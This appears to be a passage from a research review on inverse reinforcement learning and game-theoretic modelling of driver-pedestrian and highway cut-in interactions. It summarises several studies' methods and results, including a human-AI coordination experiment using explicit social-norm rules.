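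Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, fitted two-player games to recordings from German highways. One driver chooses whether to cut into a tight gap, and the driver behind the gap chooses whether to yield. One version of the model had the best precision, 51.0%, so about half the cut-ins it predicted happened. Another had the best recall, 49.0%, so it predicted about half the cut-ins that happened. An earlier game model with hand-specified rewards had a precision of only 4.4%, but its designers had built it for lane changes in general. Song's data come from passive observation, so they don't show how drivers would respond to a car that acted on the fitted rewards.

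A reward fitted to pedestrians' behaviour can reflect the limits of what they see as well as what they want. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) describes earlier work that recovered rewards from real near misses, and warns that models that assume pedestrians have full information may misrepresent their decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) considers another limit, how far ahead people plan, using data from 52 participants in a simulated road-crossing task. It models each participant as a single agent in traffic, not as a player in a game.

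Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning people a goal in a laboratory game. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), online participants played repeatedly against a learning machine and tried to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size was the cost the experimenters had assigned them to minimize.

The study closest to the crossing example is *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people, with one player controlling a car and the other a pedestrian. Whoever passed first earned 50 points. Players lost points for changing speed, and in a collision the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. In the smoothest encounters, one player claimed priority and the other gave way early. The researchers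 also estimated, throughout each encounter, how much weight each player put on the other's payoff, and found that these weights were complementary when coordination went well. A fitted reward that included only a player's own points would not capture this pattern.

They argue that demonstrations and optimised rewards alone don't fully reveal such norms, so they gave AI agents explicit rules about predictability, complementary priorities and who has the advantage. In live play with people, the resulting agent scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans. The agent already had both players' payoffs from the scoring rules, so it didn't have to infer the other player's goals.
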